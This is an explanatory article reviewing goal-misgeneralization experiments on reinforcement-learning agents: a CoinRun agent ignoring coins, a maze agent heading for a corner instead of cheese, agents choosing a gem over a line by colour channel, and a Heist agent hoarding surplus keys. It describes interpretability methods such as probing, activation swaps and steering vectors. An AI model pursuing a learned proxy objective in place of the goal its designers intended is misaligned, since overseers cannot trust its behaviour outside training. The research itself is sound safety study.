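Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies directly on the modified levels to choose, at each step, whether the ordinary agent or the expert would make the next move. One helper received the picture, and the other received only the activity of the ordinary agent's penultimate layer, the last stage before the choice of move. Both did far better than the methods that had not trained on the modified levels. The helper with the picture chose the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the agent's internal activity chose the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent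 without one, and it seemed to respond to ledges, where the height and length of a jump matter.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representations do not capture the coin's existence. If the penultimate layer had carried a clear signal of the coin, training would have strongly rewarded the second helper for using it, as the first helper did. But the coin often lay on a ledge in these levels, so the helper could do well by calling on the expert near ledges and may never have needed a fainter signal. The result also covers only the penultimate layer. A network could detect the coin in its third layer and discard that information in later layers, because its choice of move had never depended on it.

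The finding is still evidence against the view that the agent detects the coin when choosing an action and ignores it. It also fits poorly with the slight attraction to visible coins that Langosco and colleagues measured, since a coin can only attract the agent if some trace of it reaches the actor's output. That trace might be too weak for the helper to use, or the two agents might differ.

None of these studies directly tested whether the policy's layers encode the position of a moved coin. The usual way to test this is with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Researchers could run the agent through levels with the coin in many places, record each layer's activity, and check how deep in the network a probe can still locate the coin. Success near the output would be much more informative than success in the first layers, which would mean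 little because almost any early layer preserves some of the image, including the coin.

Even then, a probe shows only that the information is present. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studies a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle, makes this point and therefore edits the network's activity to see whether its moves change to match. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) raises the same objection to both attribution and probing, and proposes a way to check probes by intervention, demonstrated on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The equivalent for CoinRun would be to strengthen the coin signal in the policy's layers and see whether the agent turns towards the coin. If it did, the network would be able to pursue a coin, but its signal would be too weak when the coin was out of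 its usual place. If the signal was already strong and strengthening it changed nothing, the policy would be detecting the coin but not using it.

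## The maze agent that represents the cheese and sometimes ignores it

Researchers have run this kind of test on another agent, which steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the same algorithm and type of network as their CoinRun agent, again on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The maze game also belongs to Procgen. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so the cheese is always on the screen. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

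### From one square to a large region

In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the top right corner during training and put it in random places for the test. The agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. As in CoinRun, the object had always been in the same place during training, so the agent could earn every reward without looking at the cheese.

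Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right. The region's side ranged from 1 to 16 squares, in mazes up to 25 squares across. With any region larger than one square, an agent that goes to the corner and stops there will often miss the cheese. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

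This is less surprising given how little reward such an agent loses in training. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so heading for the top right is correct for most of the journey, and the exact position of the cheese matters only towards the end. The mouse may sometimes overshoot and have to come back, but with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, ten wasted steps reduce the reward by about 1 per cent. A policy of heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese once it is near would therefore score almost as well as one that aims for the cheese from the start.

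### How often the agent gets the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares. To find out what it was heading for, they needed mazes where reaching the cheese and reaching the corner take different moves. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The mouse's routes to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and you can't tell from the mouse's path which of the two attracts it.

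The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so it usually does what its trainers wanted, even in mazes chosen to make that difficult. Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) first described the work in a forum post with the same title. In a footnote, they warn that the mazes shown there give a slanted impression, because they picked them to show both kinds of behaviour.

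The agent's 71.4 per cent success rate is also better evidence of cheese-seeking than the corresponding CoinRun figure is of coin-seeking. The standard CoinRun agent got a randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a policy that ignored the picture did nearly as well, because coins often lie in the agent's path. In these mazes the cheese never lies on the direct route to the corner. The agent moves with some randomness, so it may reach cheese a square or two off that route by chance, but this can hardly explain how often it succeeds.

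In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The researchers acknowledge in their forum post that they first dismissed these cases as exceptions, because they expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner. They came to think that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of the two.

### Three distances

Mini and colleagues next used logistic regression to predict, from the layout of a maze, whether the agent would get the cheese. The model gives the probability that it does as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃. x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance between those two squares. They fitted the coefficients b on four fifths of the mazes, predicted the outcome in the rest, and repeated this with ten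 random splits. All three distances had negative coefficients, so the agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of them was larger.

| Features used | Share of outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

Using the three distances reduces the share of wrong predictions from 28.6 to 17.6 per cent. The agent's failures therefore follow a pattern, although more than half of the errors remain. Most of the improvement comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. For example, in one maze from the forum post, the mouse makes a detour of four squares for the cheese. In another, it won't make a detour of two squares, even though the cheese is also closer in a straight line, because that cheese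 is farther from the corner.

Mini and colleagues put more emphasis on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Discounting gives an agent a reason to care how many steps away a reward is, but not how close it is in a straight line, since walls can make the path to nearby cheese long. They conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, and they call this perceptual activation.

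The evidence that straight-line distance has its own effect is fairly thin. Cheese that is close in a straight line is usually also few steps away (the correlation is 0.886), so the two effects are hard to separate. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes in 5,239. When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for thirteen networks, trained with regions from 3 to 15 squares wide, the straight-line coefficient was zero for three of them and positive for a fourth. The coefficients of the other two distances were negative for all thirteen. With only about 550 mazes per network, the regression could easily have missed a weak effect by chance. But one of the researchers reported in the forum post's comments that straight-line distance had also failed to predict the outcome in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 attempts.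 Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps, although they suspect that both matter.

### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues compared these grids across mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that track it. In channel 55, for instance, the numbers are positive around the cheese, wherever it is, and negative elsewhere.

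A channel's activity may track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers tested for an effect by swapping activity between mazes. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved there. In 200 mazes, swapping in values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

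The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry some information about other things. Mini and colleagues found weaker support for the idea that the channels track the cheese's location when they measured how much the swaps changed move probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. For the 11 cheese channels, the average change was 1.26 per cent when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was somewhere else, but the researchers had expected a bigger difference. The average may understate the effect, because it counts corridor squares, where the mouse has little to decide, as much as forks.

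They also redirected the agent by setting one entry in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and letting the rest of the network run normally. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere.

The edit doesn't work for every square. To measure how well it works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated (p₁p₂…pₜ)^(1/t) for each square, where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t correct moves on the direct route there. This is the geometric mean of the move probabilities, so it doesn't automatically fall as the route gets longer. In 13 by 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all 11 channels. Even at 0.7 per move, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3 per cent of the time, though it might still reach the square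 less directly.

The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the corner. One of the researchers guessed, without running the numbers, that in the largest mazes an edit would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

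### Hiding the cheese and amplifying it

Their other method changes the whole layer at once. With the mouse at its starting square, they recorded the layer's activity, a, with the cheese in the maze and again with it removed. They call the difference, v = a(cheese) − a(no cheese), the cheese vector. They then added αv to the layer's activity wherever the mouse went in that maze, setting α to −1 to subtract the vector or +1 to add it.

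Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. One of the researchers suggested that the subtraction stops the network from detecting cheese at that location. If so, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese in the same place. It did, and it still worked when the cheese was up to about two squares away from that place. The modified agent should also behave just as the unmodified agent does in the same maze without cheese, and it did in many mazes but not in a few.

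Like the CoinRun network without its buzzsaw feature, the modified agent keeps its other skills. It still finds its way through the maze and often heads for the top right. From the mouse's path alone, an observer could not tell the modified agent from an unmodified agent that was ignoring the cheese.

Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. If the agent sometimes ignored the cheese because the signal at this layer was too faint, strengthening the signal should have helped. The result fits the forum post's suggestion that the network already detects the cheese well enough, so a stronger signal adds no new information. It isn't conclusive, because activity this strong never occurred in training, and the later layers may not process it as a clearer view of the cheese.

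The swaps are further evidence that the channels register distant cheese but the rest of the network often doesn't act on it. When the 11 channels carried activity from a maze with the cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to where the cheese was in that maze. When the cheese in the other maze was far from the corner, the agent usually went to the corner instead.

A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to indicate which way the mouse should go. When the cheese was in the 5 by 5 training region, following these channels led to the cheese. When it was outside, they often pointed to the top right instead. In those cases, the network fails to turn the cheese's position into directions for reaching it somewhere between its middle layers and this one.

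### Several goals or a limited skill

These results largely rule out the explanation that the agent can't detect the cheese. They also rule out the simplest wrong-goal reading, that the agent wants to reach the top-right corner and is indifferent to cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The goal of getting the cheese is stronger when the cheese is near the mouse or the corner, and otherwise the agent mostly goes towards the top right.

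This conclusion draws on shard theory, the view that training produces many small influences on decisions, each active in particular circumstances. The follow-up post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, describes the final choice similarly, with some parts of the network pushing for the move towards the cheese, others pushing for the move towards the corner, and the mouse going whichever way the total push is stronger.

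Some of the interventions support the idea that the cheese and the corner influence the agent separately. Mini and colleagues made a second vector, for the corner, by subtracting the activity in the original maze from the activity in a maze altered so that the mouse could get farther into the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. When they added it and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, each had its usual effect.

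It is less clear that the influences should be called goals. A commenter under the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that a motivation has to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually. On this view, changing where the agent believes the cheese is is one way to redirect its cheese-seeking. This is a reasonable account of how a network could have motivations, but it doesn't show that this channel is part of one. The swaps and edits would have the same results if the channel carried only a belief and something later in the network supplied the goal.

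The alternative is that the agent's skill is limited: it can detect cheese anywhere but can reliably reach it only when it is near the mouse or near the region where the agent trained. The network's design makes this plausible. According to the forum post, each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring parts of the picture, and the layers that combine the whole picture come at the end. To work out how the mouse should move towards distant cheese, the network must relay information across many squares in a fixed number of layers. If straight-line distance does affect the agent's choice, this limit would explain it without a goal that switches on when the cheese looks close.

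A defender of the goal account can point out that the same agent finds its way from the bottom left of a large maze to the top right, which is often much farther than the cheese it passes up. In one maze in the forum post, the mouse gets within three squares of the cheese and then goes to the corner. Three squares are unlikely to exceed the range of its route-finding. The pair of mazes in which the agent took a four-square detour but did not take a two-square one is also hard to reconcile with the limited-skill account.

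But the agent may not have a general skill of finding routes. In training, every route it needed led to the top right, so it could have learned to reach that region well without learning to reach arbitrary squares. A commenter was surprised that the cheese's distance from the corner mattered so much, given that convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere. The final layers do not, and they were trained only with cheese in the top right. Similarly, the CoinRun network's upper layers were never trained with a coin behind the agent. *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) reports that nearness to the cheese has its greatest influence in the later layers, particularly the one just before the critic's output. This is equally consistent with a skill or a goal that depends on position.

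The goal account and the skill account predict almost the same behaviour. When the cheese is far from the corner, the agent has either a weaker goal of reaching the cheese or less ability to turn the cheese's position into a route. Under either account, the push towards the cheese weakens and the push towards the corner prevails, so the agent goes competently to the corner. The regression's accuracy of 82.4 per cent doesn't favour the goal account, because the regression uses only distances and would predict just as well whatever we called the mechanism.

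Testing whether the agent can reach distant cheese when nothing draws it to the corner would distinguish a wrong goal from a failed skill. Subtracting the corner vector might have made this test possible by removing the attraction to the corner, so that the researchers could see whether the agent went to cheese it normally ignored. But to their surprise, subtracting the vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

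### Agents that trained with the cheese in one place

Mini and colleagues examined an agent trained with the cheese placed within a region of 5 by 5 squares. The agent had to locate the cheese to earn its reward reliably, so training strongly favored developing channels that do this. In the best-known version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the same corner square during training, so the agent only needed to know where the corner was.

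The two kinds of agent also behave differently. Mini and colleagues briefly tested the networks trained with regions one and two squares wide, found that they did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares, and left both out of their statistics. These networks might still contain channels that follow the cheese, because an object that stands out in the picture probably leaves some trace in the early layers. But if they have nothing comparable to channel 55, the perceptual reading would be much more plausible for them than for the 5 by 5 agent.

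The original CoinRun agent is more like the fixed-corner agent, because its coin was always beside the wall, and the feature that responded to coins in ordinary levels seemed to lose most of its effect when the coin moved. The 5 by 5 agent is more like the one that Shah and colleagues trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. That agent then collected coins throughout the level, but the 5 by 5 agent still misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square. One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent passes close to most coins on its way to the right, while the mouse has to leave its route and find a new one to reach the cheese.

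## The maze agent choosing between a yellow gem and a red line

In the coin and cheese experiments, the agent could follow either an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which the agent couldn't rely on place, because they replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and put it in a random spot in every training maze. For the test, they removed the yellow line and put two objects in random spots: a yellow gem, which matched the original target's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape.

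The agent took the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach it. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise navigated well. jbkjr and Langosco report the same result for the 2021 version of the experiment, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always went for a yellow star instead of a red gem.

Whether the agent failed depends on what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the coin was still present in the test, so the training reward still determined what counted as success. The maze agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, but the test mazes contain none, so the training reward doesn't determine which object it should choose. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. If the designers had wanted yellow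 things, the agent would have generalized perfectly. The experiment is therefore a weak example of a wrong goal, but it is useful for studying how an agent identifies its target.

### Lines that vanished from the picture

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result with the original code and found a flaw in that code. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. The largest mazes are 25 squares across, so each of their squares ends up two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When the objects were still visible, they were one to four coloured pixels in size. The gem and the yellow line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few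 yellow pixels on it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak because half the time the agent had no red line in its picture. But we can estimate how much of the 89 per cent this flaw explains. An agent equally drawn to both objects would take the gem when only the gem is visible, take the line when only the line is visible, and otherwise pick each half the time. Its share of gems would be ½ + ½(G − L), where G is the share of mazes in which only the gem is visible and L the share in which only the line is. G − L equals 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, however often the two objects vanish together, so this agent would take the gem about 65 per cent of the time. The real agent took it 89 per cent of the time, and over 102 attempts chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The vanishing lines probably exaggerated the preference, but they can't account for all of it.

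Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game to get rid of the problem. Its mazes are all 5 by 5 squares, so the shapes are visible even in the small picture. They redrew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends, so the mouse can always reach one object without stepping on the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours.

The first agent Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained still preferred the gem. According to their companion forum post, also called *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, it reached the gem first 81 per cent of the time and needed about four steps. They treat 80 per cent as a full preference in this game because an agent given a yellow line and an invisible second object stepped on the invisible one by accident about 20 per cent of the time.

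### A hundred agents that differ only by chance

They then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and took the same test of 1,000 new mazes. They measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random.

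With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and kept their skill. Several were just as skilful but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. For example, Agent-3016 went for the green line and Agent-3472 for the gem, though both were fully competent and their training differed only in the seed. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, and some lost skill.

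These results are hard to describe in terms of colour and shape as people understand them. An agent pursuing either yellow objects or lines should treat red and green lines alike, rejecting both if its goal was yellow and accepting both if its goal was lines.

### What one colour channel can show

The explanation Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from the format of the picture. The agent receives three grids of brightness values from 0 to 255, one for each of the red, green and blue channels of the input image. (These are different from the channels inside the cheese agent's network, such as channel 55.) Yellow is simply red plus green. On a black background, the objects have these values:

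| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

In training, the yellow line stood out in both the red and the green channel, so either was enough to find it. The task was underspecified, and the seed could decide which channel an agent came to use. Suppose one agent uses only the red channel, another only the green, and both head for whatever is bright there. To the red-channel agent, a red line is exactly as bright as a yellow one. The green-channel agent does not register a red line at all. They should choose as follows:

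| Objects offered | Red-channel agent | Green-channel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | No preference | Gem |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem | No preference |
| Blue line, yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line, green line | Red line | Green line |

Every agent preferred the gem to the blue line, which fits an explanation based on brightness. The original result, in which the green-channel agent chose the gem over the red line, fits too. But brightness alone predicts a tie between the gem and the green line, and many agents preferred the line, so shape must have broken the tie. In the green channel, a green line looks identical to the yellow line from training, whereas the gem is equally bright but has a different outline.

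The same reasoning raises a problem for the idea that some agents used the red channel. To such an agent, the red line is identical to the training target, so it should prefer the line to the gem, or at most be indifferent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that preferred the gem to the green line used the red channel. If so, those agents should not have preferred the gem in the red-line test, yet only several of the 100 agents were indifferent there.

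One possible explanation is that many agents use both the red and green channels. Let r and g be the weights an agent gives to red and green, with r + g = 1, and let s be the strength of its response to a gem compared with a line of the same colour. Its response is s for the yellow gem, r for the red line and g for the green line. If s = 0.7, an agent with equal weights prefers the gem to either line, while an agent with g = 0.9 prefers the green line to the gem and the gem to the red line. The results would fit this explanation if most of the agents gave more weight to green and the rest weighted both channels fairly evenly. This is only a sketch, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the channels from the agents' choices and did not examine the networks.

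There is some evidence that the agents' possible lean towards green comes from the mazes' textured backgrounds. The colours of these backgrounds are unevenly spread across the three colour channels, which can make an object stand out more in one channel than in another. For 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. When offered a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which also suggests that they used both channels.

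The new agents allowed a more direct test of whether the channel matters. If it does, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both choices come from relying on green. A regression across the agents gave an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), so the first preference accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship and think another factor is also involved. Shape is an obvious candidate. Agent-8894 prefers the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so for this agent the wrong shape outweighs the match in colour. In terms of the weights above, s must be smaller than r, and r smaller than a half.

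### Results the channels don't explain

Some agents lost skill when offered a blue line and a gem, although the gem was as bright in the red and green channels as the training target had been. These agents may depend more on shape. The blue line has the right shape but in the wrong channel, and the gem is bright but has the wrong shape, so neither would attract them much.

A harder case involves 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected all of these agents to generalize in the same way. They then had the agents choose between a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training target in the red channel, so the agents should have preferred it. Instead, they split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain why.

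In other tests, some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80 per cent of the time. Even an agent with a full preference for red should choose it only about 80 per cent of the time, because it would stumble on the other object in the remaining fifth. These agents seemed to be avoiding the other line, perhaps because the network treats it like a wall. If brightness in the green channel repels such an agent, a yellow line would attract it through the red channel and repel it through the green. This would not explain why Agent-1983, which was trained only on red lines, slightly prefers a blue line to a red gem.

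Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so agents can find it in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and looked for unusual behaviour. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 stood out because they did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, apparently ignoring the blue channel.

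The outliers also tell us something about the other agents. An agent that used only the red channel, or only the green, could not tell a white line from a yellow one. If just two agents out of 512 failed to prefer the white line, nearly all the rest must have made some use of blue. An agent that added up brightness across all three channels and ignored shape would choose a white gem over a yellow line because the gem is brighter, but only Agent-439 did this strongly and capably. Detecting the target through one channel therefore describes the extremes better than the typical agent in this group, which probably combined several channels and gave some weight to shape.

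These agents were selected for being odd, and a search across 512 agents and 11 tests will always find some that are. But each was tested on 1,000 mazes per pair, so a strong preference is probably a real property of that agent rather than a fluke of the test. Retraining with another seed would probably remove it. In the original experiment, Langosco and colleagues saw the preference for the gem with several seeds, but a handful of runs could not have revealed an agent as rare as one in 500.

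### When shape wins

In the more recent *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually matters more than colour. They trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 objects, with one agent for each. They then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Other agents, trained with a second, unrewarded object present, brought the total to 298.

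For the tests, Brown and Young added one colour and two shapes that no agent had been rewarded for reaching, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To test whether an agent's choices were consistent with each other, they gave each object a rating for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. If V is an object's rating, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)), so an object rated 100 points higher than another should be chosen about 64 per cent of the time. They fitted the ratings on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding held-out pairs where the agent's choices were nearly even, the agent chose the higher-rated object more often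 in 89.73 per cent of them.

An agent's preferences can mostly be put in a single order, which is a good result given that training never presented a choice between two rewarded objects. The result doesn't show where the order comes from, because a detector that responds to each object with a fixed strength would also produce consistent ratings.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from training history. In it, an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape, and training on an object raises the values of its features. Some features gain value faster than others. The fitted strengths for the features used as training targets are:

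| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than red or blue. Individual agents show the same pattern. The agent trained on a red cross strongly prefers crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly prefers red things and only weakly prefers diamonds.

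The model also describes how an earlier target affects later learning. Each update contains the factor 1 − τv, where v is the target's current value and τ is a constant fitted at about 0.7, so the agent learns less when the target's value is already high. An agent trained first on a red diamond already values red, which is enough to find a red cross. When it then trains on the red cross, it comes to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

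### Why the two studies disagree

Object size partly explains why Brown and Young's results differ from those of the original experiment. In their mazes, every square is 16 by 16 pixels. In the largest of the original mazes, an object was a few pixels at most, so there was hardly any shape to learn and colour was the only reliable cue. Object size doesn't explain the result in the simplified mazes, where a square is about 13 pixels wide and agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

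The choice of shape probably also matters. The 2021 experiment trained its agent on a gem, and the closest of Brown and Young's shapes is the diamond, the only one that lost to red and blue. No one in these studies trained on both a diagonal line and a cross, so we don't know how strong a diagonal line would be compared with a cross.

The colours also differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's yellow target shares the red channel with the red line and the green channel with the green line. Brown and Young's red, green and blue are each bright in a single, different channel. One might expect this to make colour more important, since an agent that looks for brightness in the red channel would miss a blue cross.

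But the background could reverse the effect. Black walls and black objects are visible in Brown and Young's mazes, so the floor must be lighter than black. If it is white, red and blue crosses both look dark against a bright floor in the green channel. An agent that relied on that channel could tell a cross from a diamond but not a red cross from a blue one. It would seem to prefer shape to colour for much the same reason that a green-channel agent in the other study seems to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Brown and Young did not test this. They attribute the strong influence of shape to convolutional networks' known tendency to classify by shape, and both explanations could be partly right.

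The two studies also used different networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept the larger architecture of the original experiment, while Brown and Young used a plain network with three convolutional layers. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having so many related agents serves a similar purpose to using several seeds, which is reasonable for the averages. The argument is weaker for the contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent, because each is a single run and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse a preference.

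### A goal, a perceptual limit or both

An agent that uses only the green channel and consistently passes the red line to reach the yellow gem arguably has a goal, because "it heads for things that are bright in the green channel" predicts what it does in maze after maze. It reaches the gem in about four steps. This behavior is enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, as long as the designers wanted the agent to go to lines. The agent also didn't misperceive anything in training, where brightness in the green channel was enough to identify the target.

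The case for a perceptual limit is that the agent couldn't see the red line, so it never rejected it. Similarly, a person who picks a yellow berry because they can't see a red one among green leaves has not shown a preference for yellow. Many agents chose a green line over the gem, which supports this view because the green line has the same shape as the red one and differs only in being visible in the channel the agent uses.

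This limit differs from the one in the original experiment, where shrinking the picture erased the red line, so no amount of training could have taught the network to detect it. In the simplified mazes, the red line is in the input at full brightness in the red channel, but the network has not learned to use it because training never required it to. "Both" is therefore the most natural answer to whether an agent that uses one channel has the wrong goal or a failed skill. The agent learned what to pursue and what to detect in the same process, which produced a single detector for both.

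Agents that use both channels do register the red line, but they respond more strongly to the yellow gem, so it makes more sense to say that they prefer the gem. In a test with both objects, however, they behave just like the agent that can't detect the line. Giving each agent a red line on its own would distinguish them. An agent that registers the line should go straight to it, and one that doesn't should wander as it would in an empty maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not report this test, but they report a similar comparison between two of their white-line agents. Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both strongly prefer blue lines. When the choice is between a red line and a green line, Agent-1278 loses its skill, while Agent-410 still manages. Agent-1278 apparently needs the blue channel to find anything, whereas Agent-410 can find the other lines but chooses blue when it is available.

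Even Agent-410's preference might only mean that blue lines produce a stronger signal in its network. But that is a much weaker claim than saying the agent can't detect the others, and it is hard to see how a preference in a network like this could be anything other than one signal outweighing another.

An agent that takes the gem in half of the mazes might still be choosing consistently, based on something about each maze that the average doesn't show. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no apparent reason, and suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. The same 50 per cent rate could also arise if the agent failed to detect the gem in some mazes and the line in others.

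## The keys-and-chests agent that collects surplus keys

When the maze agents chose a gem over a line, it was often unclear whether they had registered the line. There is little such doubt in the keys-and-chests game, which Langosco and colleagues also ran, because the agent still opens chests, as it was rewarded for doing in training. But it also goes out of its way to collect keys it doesn't need.

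Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019. An agent moves through a maze, picking up keys by stepping on them and opening chests by stepping on them while carrying a key. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns reward. Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. It would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key, so it could do well just by collecting keys, and he hoped it would learn that simpler objective. An agent with that objective would spend its time collecting keys and earn no reward in a maze with many keys and few chests.

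Barnett wanted an example of a trained network that searches internally for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Readers replied that hoarding keys would not prove internal search, but would still usefully demonstrate a wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues make no claim about internal search.

He also compared the agent to people, who evolved when calories were scarce and still crave them now that they are plentiful. This comparison favours the wrong-goal explanation from the start, because people who overeat usually know they have more food than they need, whereas an agent that hoards keys may have no way of telling that it has enough.

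### What the agent did

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another Procgen game. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys, although it could use only half of them, before opening the remaining chests. The game shows the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the picture, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the displayed keys. It left one or more chests unopened, even though it already had the keys to open them.

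Langosco and colleagues describe the behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that the agent learned it partly because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests. Picking up a key earned no reward, but it made reward more likely, and in PPO that is enough to reinforce the moves that led to the key.

A graph in the paper's appendix shows that the average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. The size of the gap is hard to interpret without knowing how many chests the agent could have opened in each. If the test mazes swapped the training numbers of keys and chests, the maximum was the same in both. If the test mazes had fewer chests than the training mazes had keys, even a perfect agent would have earned less.

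### What a surplus key costs

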